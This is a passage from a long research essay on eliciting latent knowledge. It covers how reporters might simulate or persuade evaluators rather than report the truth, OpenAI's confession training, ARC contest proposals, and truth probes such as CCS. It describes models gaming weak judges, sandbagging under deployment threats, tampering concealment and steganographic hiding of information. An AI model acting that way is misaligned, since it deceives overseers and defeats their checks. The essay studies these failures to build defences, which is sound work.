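The evaluator now reads the answers before judging them, so a false answer that creates doubt can avoid the penalty. Suppose the video shows a man leaving with a bag, and the alternative answer is "No, he has taken the diamond". Almost every evaluator would find a bare "yes" clearly worse. If the story about the jeweller makes 40% of them unsure, the expected loss falls from about 1 to 0.6. If it makes all of them unsure, the loss falls to 0, the same as for the honest answer. The data then no longer distinguish the two reporters, and which one training produces again depends on inductive bias.

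Still, the rule gives a reporter less to gain from persuasion than ordinary ratings do. Ratings can keep rising as an answer becomes more pleasing, but under this rule an honest answer already has the lowest possible loss if nobody considers it clearly worse than A′. Persuasion can improve on honesty only where evaluators are confidently mistaken, and in those cases an honest reporter is also free to explain its answer. This advantage depends heavily on where A′ comes from, which ARC's outline leaves open. If developers trained a second system to write alternatives that beat A, a persuasive falsehood could make a true answer look clearly worse.

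### Critics, error margins and influential examples

Under this rule, the harm comes from confident human mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a judgement might be wrong, so that the evaluator can withhold it. Losing many labels this way is acceptable as long as enough confident ones remain. They expect finding these mistakes to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude, since it could identify where the two differ.

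A critic that can only raise doubts seems safer than an assistant that can argue for any conclusion, because it cannot directly make the evaluator confident of something false. But it could still bias the data by choosing what to question. If it cast doubt mainly on correct judgements that would have penalised false answers, those judgements would be dropped from the data and the false answers would not be penalised. It could also fail to report a mistake it had detected. The critic therefore needs its own incentive to be honest, and approval from the evaluator it is correcting would be a poor one.

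The required accuracy could be very high. Christiano and colleagues give the example of collecting a billion data points without a single error, for which they name an error rate of one in a billion. Even that rate may be too high. If errors are independent, the chance of having none is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 0.37

and a rate of one in ten billion would raise it to about 0.90. Christiano and colleagues think that very low rates are achievable with enough care and paranoia, at least on cases where people feel sure, but that applying so much care to every data point might cost too much.

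A reporter that learned from fewer examples would tolerate a higher error rate, but methods for learning faster, such as weight sharing, may favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest taking the most care over the labels that most affect the reporter. If a few wrong labels are enough to make training produce the human simulator instead of the honest reporter, those labels must have an unusually large effect on the reporter's behaviour. Developers could look for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if it had not learned from a given example. They would choose some situations in which the two reporters disagree, find the training examples that most affect the answers there, and relabel or discard those examples.

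This works only if training on clean data would favour the honest reporter and developers are careful about what they discard. An operator's correct label on a trick that fools every observer is also surprising and influential, and it favours the direct translator. Having someone who knows what happened relabel odd examples is therefore safer than deleting them. The method would also miss persuasion if convincing falsehoods often won approval, because the misleading approvals would be a regular pattern in the data instead of a few outliers.

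### Confessions

OpenAI researchers have tried a different change to the rewards, using working language models. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss and extend their earlier paper on training a model to write a separate report, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists what its answer was supposed to achieve, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. The first model keeps the reward for its answer even if it admits that it cheated.

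Since the judge reads the confession before scoring it, this is approval training, and it favours honesty only if honest confessions convince the judge more often than false ones. Barak and colleagues argue that they usually will. In their example, a model can write a program that has a 10% chance of passing the tests or try to trick the tests with a 50% chance of success, so tricking them has the higher expected reward. In its confession, the model could then claim that the program works, which might fool the judge half the time, or show exactly how it tricked the tests. The honest confession gets more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time. Checking one admitted fault is also easier for the judge than searching an answer for every possible fault.

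They tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge that scored both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. Wu says in an online discussion of the work that the judge at first recognised about half of the answers with wrong counts, and fewer as the model learned the trick. Over the same training, the share of confessions that admitted the wrong counts rose to nearly 100%.

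This is encouraging, because a model that simulated the judge could have repeated the false counts in its confession. However, Wu acknowledges that the team did not run the same training without rewarding confessions, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed. Wu expects that confessions would have been much less accurate without it. A wrong word count is also easy to verify once someone points it out, unlike the facts that make ELK difficult.

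Barak and colleagues also compared a newer model's confessions before and after training, on tests unlike the training tasks. Training made the model more likely to say plainly that its misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, but made little difference when it had not misbehaved. One test had the opposite result. It told the model that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, a warning that leads some models to answer badly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted to wrong answers but did not say that it had given them to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline. For ELK, though, the motive is what matters, because an evaluator can see that an answer is wrong but not why the model gave it.

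It is also unclear whether the improvement reflects greater honesty. Wu reports that the team found no intentional omissions in the model's inaccurate confessions from before the training, so there may have been few lies to remove. He accepts that the trained model may simply be more thorough, though he does not rule out that it is also more honest. The judge used in training favored longer confessions, and a longer confession is more likely to mention the fault that a test checks for. On some tests, the model also became slightly more likely to confess to things it had not done. But the tests used different judging instructions from the training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned what the training judge favored.

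A more basic objection is that the confession might become a human simulator, or more exactly an evaluation simulator. A model that had tampered with a camera in a way the judge was unlikely to notice could report that everything went well, or admit only a trivial mistake. To check that report, the judge would have to search for hidden faults, which is as hard as checking the original answer. Suppose the judge would detect the concealed tampering 1% of the time, but would misunderstand and reject an honest account of it 5% of the time. If an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns 0, concealment earns 0.99 points on average and honesty earns 0.95.

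Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the "path of least resistance" even if the judge can be fooled, because a model that cheated already has the evidence to prove it, while a successful lie takes more work. This is most convincing when the model cannot be sure what the judge will notice. Developers can increase that uncertainty by giving the judge more computing time than the model, and they can heavily punish any concealment they detect. In the example, a penalty of more than 4 points would give honesty the higher expected reward. But if the judge detected only one case in 10,000, the penalty would have to exceed 499 points, and if it never detected any, no penalty would be large enough. The approach therefore works much better for cheating that a judge might discover than for tampering that only the model understands.

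Developers could also plant subtle opportunities to cheat in the training tasks and reward the model for confessing to cheating that the judge would have missed. The labels would be accurate because the developers had planted the opportunities themselves, which makes this a version of operator labelling. This training might teach a general habit of disclosure, but it might equally teach the model to confess only to the kinds of cheating that developers can think of.

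## Remedies that penalise how the human simulator computes

In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to submit solutions, ARC's researchers suspect that better data alone cannot solve ELK. They think the loss probably needs a term that depends on how the model works inside. Such a term is a regulariser, a penalty that makes training prefer one kind of model among those that fit the data equally well:

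total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no errors, so the direct translator and the human simulator have the same answer loss. Any positive λ then favours whichever has the lower penalty. They look for something that a human simulator has to do and a direct translator does not, and penalise that.

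If the labels contain errors that the human simulator reproduces, its answer loss is lower than the direct translator's, and the difference in penalties has to outweigh that advantage. In the earlier example, where labellers mislabelled 50 replicas among 100,000 cases, the direct translator's average answer loss is 0.0005 higher. With λ = 0.1, the value in ARC's sample code, the direct translator's penalty would have to be lower by more than 0.005. Approval training can require a much bigger difference. When the engineer accepts a false argument about a lock 97% of the time and an honest test 95% of the time, the honest reporter's answer loss is 0.02 higher, so its penalty would have to be lower by more than 0.2. Developers could raise λ, but a very large λ favours reporters that answer badly and incur almost no penalty, such as one that always says "yes".

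### Complexity and computation time

In the Game of Life example, a penalty on complexity can fail because the direct translator's dictionary can grow with the predictor while the human simulator stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues consider making the direct translator simpler by training a separate reporter for one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator would then need only a few dictionary entries, while a human simulator would still need a person's whole model of the world. Even one trustworthy reporter of this kind would be valuable, since developers could train a general reporter to agree with it. But a single entry can be arbitrarily long, so the penalty also fails for a single-question reporter if the predictor is large enough.

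Persuasion should make a reporter more complex, because it has to represent how people react to answers as well as what they believe. A complexity penalty would therefore count against a persuasive reporter that had to learn these reactions from scratch. It would have little effect on one that reused the predictor's model of people, or that persuaded by a short rule such as always sounding certain.

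Penalising computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the direct translator may only have to look up the result, whereas the human simulator has to run inference in the human's Bayes net for every question. This advantage disappears if the predictor is so large that lookup is slow. The direct translator might have to read a large share of the nodes in a net with 10¹³ of them, while the time needed for human-style inference stays fixed.

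That amount of computation stays fixed only if the inference is easy. If the inference were as hard as recovering an encrypted message, the direct translator would probably fail too, so the question would not separate the two reporters. Developers would need training questions that are slow to answer by human reasoning but quick to answer from the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that someone will find such questions, so they are more hopeful about this penalty than about a penalty on complexity. They would also be satisfied if an honest reporter were not quite the fastest, as long as the fastest reporter used direct translation somewhere in its computation.

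A time penalty would discourage elaborate persuasion, because finding the most convincing answer means comparing several. The AI persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also depended on length and speed. But honest explanations take time too. Pointing out that a replica lacks the original's scratch takes longer than saying "no", so a reporter under time pressure might leave out the evidence that would have convinced a doubtful evaluator.

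### Reading the predictor before it has finished

The human simulator needs the predictor's forecast of the video, which comes at the end of the predictor's computation. The direct translator needs only the earlier variables that represent the diamond. Christiano and colleagues propose letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read and penalising it for all the computation that produced them. They also penalise the reporter's own computation, since it could otherwise read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

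In one example, a robber puts up a screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and later the screen rips in view of the camera. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether anything will reveal the theft.

The penalty fails with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once he has tampered successfully, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although the robber may not yet have decided to take it. A reporter can answer "yes" at that point if it stops as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. In an invented example, this shortcut needs only the 20 units of computation that the predictor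 takes to work out the tampering. Direct translation has to wait until the predictor works out the theft, after 60 units, and a reporter that relies on the video has to wait until 100. Training may select the shortcut if it ever saves computation on the training set.

Christiano and colleagues add that the reporter can stop even earlier, once it finds that a person is very unlikely to be confident that the diamond is gone. It is enough for the evaluator to be in doubt, as it was under the rule that penalised only clearly worse answers.

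An evaluator reacts to an answer after the video, so this penalty would be highest for a persuasive reporter that waited to predict the reaction. But some reactions are predictable from the start. If evaluators accept any technical explanation of a flicker on the screen, the reporter can predict their approval before the predictor has computed what caused the flicker.

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest tried to prevent human simulation by limiting which of the predictor's variables the reporter can read. Some would give the reporter a small, fixed set of variables for each question. ARC objects that a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in an internal language, in which case no fixed set of variables would hold the facts about diamonds. Others would give many reporters random subsets of the variables, hoping that some subsets would allow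 translation but not simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, almost every subset that allows translation also allows simulation.

Another proposal is to compress the predictor's state so that it can still be used to answer questions but not to work out what the camera will show. The most compact state might be just the human simulator's beliefs about those questions, because they leave out everything that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether a model could compute that state in practice, and accepts that compression seems to make a bad reporter's job harder.

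### Reporters that fit too many predictors

A direct translator works like a dictionary for one language. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might compare the predictor's 38th node with its 187th, which would give nonsense if another predictor used those nodes for something else. The human simulator looks only at the nodes for the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with:

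penalty = log(number of predictors that the reporter works with)

A reporter "works" with a predictor, roughly, if its answers look plausible to a person given the predictor's forecast. Nobody could count all the predictors a reporter works with, so during training an algorithm would search for a simpler predictor that also works with it. The easier it is to find one, the higher the penalty.

A human simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising a description of the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a few of the predictor's nodes against the description and gives a nonsense answer if they don't match. It then works with only that predictor and needs little extra computation. Storing the description takes parameters, so a complexity penalty would help if the predictor were complicated. But even an enormous predictor can have a short description, for example if it applies the same few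 physical laws to every atom.

Even that predictor would need to know how the world starts out, including the people in it, which might make the description long after all. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they consider the question open. They see significant promise in the idea when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they take to be typical. The counterexample therefore shows that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on an ordinary neural network.

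A persuasive reporter would incur a high penalty, because a reporter that can make any forecast sound reassuring works with almost any predictor. But it could avoid the penalty in the same way as the human simulator, by giving nonsensical answers whenever it detected that it was attached to a predictor other than its own.

### An honest head that pays for itself

Christiano proposed a related algorithm in 2021, before the ELK report. It uses the honest reporter's dictionary twice, so that the saving from the second use offsets the complexity the dictionary adds. The model has two question-answering heads on one world model. The honest head translates the world model's contents into answers, and the mimicking head predicts what people would say. In an idealised version, training first chooses both heads and part of the world model. It then fills in the rest, including how people behave, and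 keeps only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions. Because the honest head already fixes how words relate to the world, requiring the heads to agree fixes much of how the modelled people use language.

In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes N bits to specify, the honest head 10,000 bits and the mimicking head 1,000. A plain simplicity penalty prefers mimicry, at N + 1,000 bits, to honesty, at N + 10,000. If agreement between the heads saves 10,000 bits, a model with both costs

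N + 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000

which is the same as mimicry alone. This only removes the disadvantage of honesty, so Christiano also wanted to include some questions that ordinary labellers get wrong and a more careful process gets right.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with Christiano, looks for dishonest models that would incur a smaller penalty than an honest one. The agreement test narrows down the world model without adding to the penalty, and a dishonest model can substitute another test that narrows it down further. For instance, it could require one part of every training example to predict another part. Developers could prevent most of this by requiring agreement on all possible inputs instead of only the training data. But people would get many of those questions wrong, so the test has to skip any question that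 the modelled person would not understand. A model can then pass by representing people who understand nothing, because the test skips every question and the model never has to learn how language works. The essay calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as "basically fatal" to that version. It suggests testing only basic facts about the world, if developers can define these without using a model of people.

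Christiano had already written, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, that he did not think his algorithm avoided the problems it was meant to solve, though he was reasonably optimistic that some approach would. Even a successful version would do little about persuasion. The mimicking head predicts what people say without access to the AI's answer, so the saving would make honesty as simple as human simulation but would not offset the extra approval that a persuasive answer can win.

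### Contradictions across many cases

A human simulator answers each question without checking whether its answers fit together. Suppose two plans involve almost the same actions and produce almost the same video, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. People should be suspicious of a reporter that mentions tampering only where they can see it. Christiano and colleagues propose running the reporter on many inputs and penalising patterns in its answers that people find implausible.

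In their example, over a certain range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. This can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. The predictor models this mechanism, so given X it puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the diamond looks safe at 50%. The human can notice X but doesn't understand its effect, and so still puts tampering at 1% and the diamond looking safe at 2%.

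The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond. If the two events are independent, both happen in 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49% of cases.

The human simulator takes the forecast videos from the predictor and interprets them as a person would. In the person's model, tampering and a successful defence each have a 1% chance, they are independent, and either one makes the diamond look safe:

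P(looks safe) = 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 1.99%

P(tampering | looks safe) = 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 50%

P(tampering and diamond safe | looks safe) = 0.0001 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.5%

The diamond is also safe in about 50% of the cases in which it looks safe. Since the predictor expects it to look safe in half of all cases with X, the human simulator reports tampering in 25% of cases, a safe diamond in 25%, and both together in

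0.5 × 0.5% = 0.25%

Christiano and colleagues give a 0.5% probability that both events occur, but this appears to be the probability when the diamond looks safe, not over all cases with X. Correcting this makes their point slightly stronger. If the events were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. In the human simulator's account they almost never occur together, although neither the person nor the predictor believes that one prevents the other.

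The pattern appears because the diamond looks safe far more often than the person expects. One explanation is enough for each reassuring video, so the human simulator rarely gives two. If reassuring videos were as rare as the person expected, the cases would average out and the two events would again look independent. With these assumptions, the size of the distortion is

P(both) / [P(tampering) × P(diamond safe)] = human's P(looks safe) / predictor's P(looks safe) ≈ 2% / 50% = 1/25

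The ratio would be 1 if the two events were independent. If people expected reassuring videos too often instead of too rarely, the two events would occur together suspiciously often and the ratio would be above 1. Developers would therefore have to find out which way people are wrong before deciding which pattern to penalise. Honest answers would also show a negative correlation if the vault had the resources either to tamper or to defend the diamond, but not both. Christiano and colleagues expect the human simulator's negative correlation to be even stronger for features like X.

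A reporter can remove the suspicious pattern without becoming honest. Christiano and colleagues call this playing the "look consistent game". The reporter starts with the human simulator's account, finds correlations that people would penalise, and changes its answers to counteract them while still explaining every video. In the vault example, it could say more often that the vault tampered with the camera and also saved the diamond. If it said this in 17% of the reassuring cases and split the rest equally between tampering alone and a safe diamond alone, the correlation would disappear.

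| Reporter, in cases with X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.3% |
| Human simulator, adjusted to look consistent | 29% | 29% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Adjusting the reporter to pass the consistency check makes its answers to the most important question worse. It now says that the diamond is safe in 29% of cases, up from 25%, when the predictor's figure is 1%. Christiano and colleagues say that a cheating reporter might also look more consistent than an honest one, because it could create correlations opposite to those that the check penalises. They have little idea whether this would ruin the approach.

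### When a coherent lie costs more than the truth

Consistency checks could still work if cheating took more computation than honesty. The reporter has no information about which other cases evaluators will compare with the present one, and there may be exponentially many possibilities. Detectives use the same difficulty when they question two suspects in separate rooms. Christiano and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that a weak verifier can check a much wider class of claims by questioning two powerful "provers" who may lie but cannot communicate than by questioning one. A single prover can compute the most convincing answer, but two must keep their answers consistent without seeing each other's questions.

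The comparison favours honesty only if the reporter needs the full predictor to keep its answers consistent. For the correlation check, it needs only the direction of people's errors about X, which it might get from a model just twice the size of the human's. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's model, reading the whole predictor once would take 10¹² units of work, while a thousand runs of the small model would take about 2,000.

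Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency would be enough to establish the truth. People usually have to choose between several consistent stories, partly by preferring simple explanations that have worked before. But Christiano and colleagues consider their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some check might give honesty a large computational advantage.

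Consistency checks are riskier when the reporter can explain its answers, because people decide which patterns are implausible. Evaluators would reject the story about the jeweller who will soon return the diamond if they compared it with a longer video in which nobody comes back. Penalising the contradiction might teach the reporter to tell the truth, but it might equally teach it to add that the jeweller has telephoned and needs another month. Approval training can favour coherence even without such checks, as it did in the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained.

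In the engineer example, the penalty for keeping the false argument consistent across all the checks would have to exceed the penalty for honest translation by more than 0.2. A gap that large seems achievable where people can check many consequences of a claim. It seems much less likely where tampering leaves no trace, because a false story then has few observable facts to contradict.

### Rewards for answers that carry information

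ARC received 197 proposals in its early 2022 contest and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions. A proposal won a prize if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and ARC then described a new one that defeated it. The listed counterexamples could all apply to the same imaginary predictor, which might be huge but simple to describe, and might predict people's mistaken beliefs before it predicts the truth. Entrants could also win by arguing that some of these features were impossible or inconsistent with one another.

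One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to hidden facts. Only the direct translator can distinguish two worlds with identical videos, so developers might reward answers that are hard to predict from the video. The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter can also get this reward by randomising. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the worlds a person would consider possible, in proportion to the probabilities the person would give them.

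A reporter that randomises its answers can score better than an honest one. Suppose that the diamond is safe in 98% of the worlds that produce a certain video, while a person who watched it would say 70%. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer, a measure of its unpredictability, is about 0.14 bits for the direct translator and 0.88 bits for the randomising reporter. A persuasive reporter could earn the same reward by varying its excuses, with a jeweller in one case and an insurance inspector in another, so the reward would encourage richer stories without making them more accurate.

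ARC gave prizes to many proposals that rewarded useful answers instead of merely varied ones. Another AI would use the answers for a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. In Victoria Krakovna's version, written with Varma and Kumar, the predictor itself has to forecast the rest of the video by questioning the reporter. A human simulator passes on less of what the model knows than a direct translator does, so the forecasts should be worse on videos that require superhuman understanding.

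This approach is vulnerable to steganography, the hiding of a message in text that appears to say something else. A reporter could encode technical details in its choice of words while giving answers that are false when read in the ordinary way. Varma, Kumar and their co-author propose penalising long or unpredictable answers and exchanges that do not look human, but they accept that this does not deal with steganography in general. The Alignment Research Center notes that a reporter can also hide information in its answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. If tampering is possible but undetectable, even the answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" could carry hidden information.

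One advantage of the scheme is that the reporter gains nothing from being persuasive, because its listener is an AI that succeeds by forecasting correctly. Developers would lose that advantage if they rewarded answers for helping a person forecast the video. According to the Alignment Research Center, a human simulator would do better than an honest reporter on that test. If the simulator says the diamond is on its pedestal, the person will correctly expect the camera to show a diamond, but if the honest reporter says a screen covers the lens, the person would also need to know what is on the screen.

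Another proposal has the predictor pass part of its work to an assistant, an AI that reasons with the human's model of the world. Honest descriptions should help the assistant do something useful. But the Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that falsely tells the assistant that a computer in the corner of the room is running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and that its output will determine what happens next. The assistant then spends its time on that calculation. The false statements succeed because they get the assistant to do this work, even though no human evaluator is involved.

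Some entrants wanted to penalise any reporter whose internal activity would help another model predict human behaviour. The penalty is also a natural remedy for persuasion, because a sophisticated persuader needs to understand its audience. The Alignment Research Center replies that training could produce a human simulator so scrambled that another model could extract nothing useful from it. If human simulation is much simpler than translation, the scrambled version may still be simpler than translation. The penalty would also miss a reporter that had learned to persuade without representing anyone's beliefs.

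### Small changes to the predictor

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, putting up the screen faster each time until it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator would describe the last two robberies in almost the same way. The human simulator would report every theft until the screen went up too fast to see, and then its answer would change abruptly to the diamond being safe.

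Developers would have to measure how much the world had changed, and the simplest measure is how much the predictor's state had changed. The Alignment Research Center objects that a small change in the state can mean a large change in the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" can change its description of the diamond from safe to stolen, and an honest reporter then has to change its answer abruptly. A persuasive reporter might avoid the penalty by changing its answer in stages, from "he has taken it" to "he may have moved it" to "it is safe".

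Under Abram Demski's proposal, developers make the smallest change to the predictor that reverses one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. The Alignment Research Center imagines a reporter that checks one part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds any, it treats the change as a coded instruction and gives the answers a person would expect in the imagined situation. People would find these answers plausible because the reporter had simulated their expectations, so the test could favour a convincing account of events that never took place.

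Another prize-winning idea is to start with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions, then improve the predictor in small steps and update the reporter each time. Many machine learning researchers hope for something similar, according to the Alignment Research Center, because keeping an honest model honest should take a smaller change than making it dishonest. This becomes difficult when the predictor acquires a completely new way of modelling the world, such as tracking individual cells instead of moving objects in the Game of Life. The reporter then has to learn a new translation, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier. The reporter could end up honest about some of the predictor's knowledge while simulating people for the rest. Approval training adds another reason to switch, since persuasive answers may win enough approval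 to outweigh the extra complexity.

These counterexamples are thought experiments, and in many of them the penalty still makes the bad reporter's task harder. Christiano and colleagues hope to exploit this by combining penalties with imitative generalisation. If a penalty were strong enough, even a dishonest reporter might have to translate the predictor's state internally and then apply shortcuts to the result. People with AI assistance would try to learn how to succeed at the same training task, and would obtain the translation and the shortcuts separately. They could then use the translation and discard the shortcuts, including any that served only to win approval. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of forcing a reporter to work this way below 50%, and people would still need to receive the information in a form they could use.

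## Reading knowledge from the model's internals

The remedies so far all score a reporter on its answers. Developers could instead look for the missing fact in the predictor's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes an input.

Reading the model's activations might avoid persuasion because they haven't been rewarded for how they impress a reader. Approval training favours convincing text, but it changes the activations only in ways that help produce that text. It doesn't reward the model for making the pattern that represents "a screen covers the lens" resemble the one for "the diamond is safe". According to a theorem by Friedl and colleagues, feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. They suggest providing feedback through interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings.

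However, using them as feedback could remove the protection. If developers rewarded the model whenever its activations looked honest, training might make the activations look honest without changing what the model does. A planner can have a similar effect with no further training. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, 20 kept the diamond safe and 980 lost it. A reader that approved all the safe plans and rejected 98% of the others would approve about 20 bad ones, so about half of the approved plans would lose the diamond.

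### How a probe learns

The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. They run statements with known labels through the network and save the activations from one layer as a list of numbers, x. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

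P(statement is true) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each statement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1.

A linear probe is too simple to compute on its own what a person would conclude from a video. It can become a human simulator only if the network already represents that conclusion in a form the probe can read, as in the weight-sharing variant of ELK, where the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people.

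Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found that a language model can contain such representations. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers paired each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true and others to predict whether the main character believed it.

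The model, Mistral-7B, has many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Probes on a large number of these heads could detect whether the statement was true. For the character's belief, probes on most heads were no more accurate than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads carried enough information for one probe to classify both at once.

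The model also seems to use these representations. Zhu and colleagues shifted its activations in the direction that the probes associated with a character holding a false belief. Its accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while a shift in a random direction left it at 33%. Its accuracy on questions about characters with true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%.

This is encouraging for ELK because a model can represent the truth separately from a person's belief, so a probe could detect one without the other. But the labels determined which one each probe found. The truth was easy to label because the stories stated that the coworker had swapped the milk. If people labelled vault videos and mistook the fakes for real diamonds, a probe trained on their labels might find the model's representation of what a viewer believes.

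### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem by training a probe without labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the probe gives each a probability of being true.

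The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second term stops a probe from getting a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. The table applies the formula to four invented probes in the robber's screen case, where the diamond has gone.

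| Probe's behaviour | p(yes, the diamond is there) | p(no, it is not) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Leans towards the truth | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Reports the truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports what a viewer believes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and his co-authors tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards one option. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%.

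In a test closer to ELK, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to get the model to continue the pattern. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still contained the information needed for the right answers when the model's outputs got worse.

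The loss is the same for a probe that reports the truth and one that reports the opposite, so Burns and his co-authors used labels to choose whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test set. This takes only one bit of information per test set, and they describe a way to do without it in principle. The more serious problem is that a probe that reports a viewer's belief also has zero loss, as the last row of the table shows.

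### The human simulator inside the probe

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions has this advantage. If a rule h assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe that gives h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has zero loss, even if h records only whether the question contains an even number of letters. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute h or that training would find such a probe. Which probe training finds depends on inductive bias, as it does with ARC's reporters.

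Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS then relies on the assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

Farquhar and his co-authors tested what happens when something else is more prominent, using movie reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt, the accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect which word was added.

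Next they introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews whom everyone supposedly agrees with, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the prompt contained Alice's verdict and then the answer under test, so the probes may only have detected whether the two words matched.

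A third experiment is harder to explain that way. In its prompt, Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt included examples of this but not her opinion on the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answers she would have given about companies but still did well on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting values. The other label-free methods mostly gave the right answers.

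Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations still contained the truth. The label-free methods could not reliably distinguish it from the other features. Farquhar and his co-authors expect the problem to persist even if researchers add more logical tests, because a simulated person's beliefs can also be consistent.

One reply, which Farquhar and his co-authors attribute to Burns, is that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. For example, they might test each feature on questions that no human can answer. A feature for ordinary human belief should give probabilities close to 50%, while a feature for the model's own knowledge should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Farquhar's team doubts that the list would be short,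 since predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Confidence would also not be enough to identify the model's knowledge, because a committed conspiracy theorist is confident about questions that nobody can answer, and a feature for that person's beliefs would pass the same test.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

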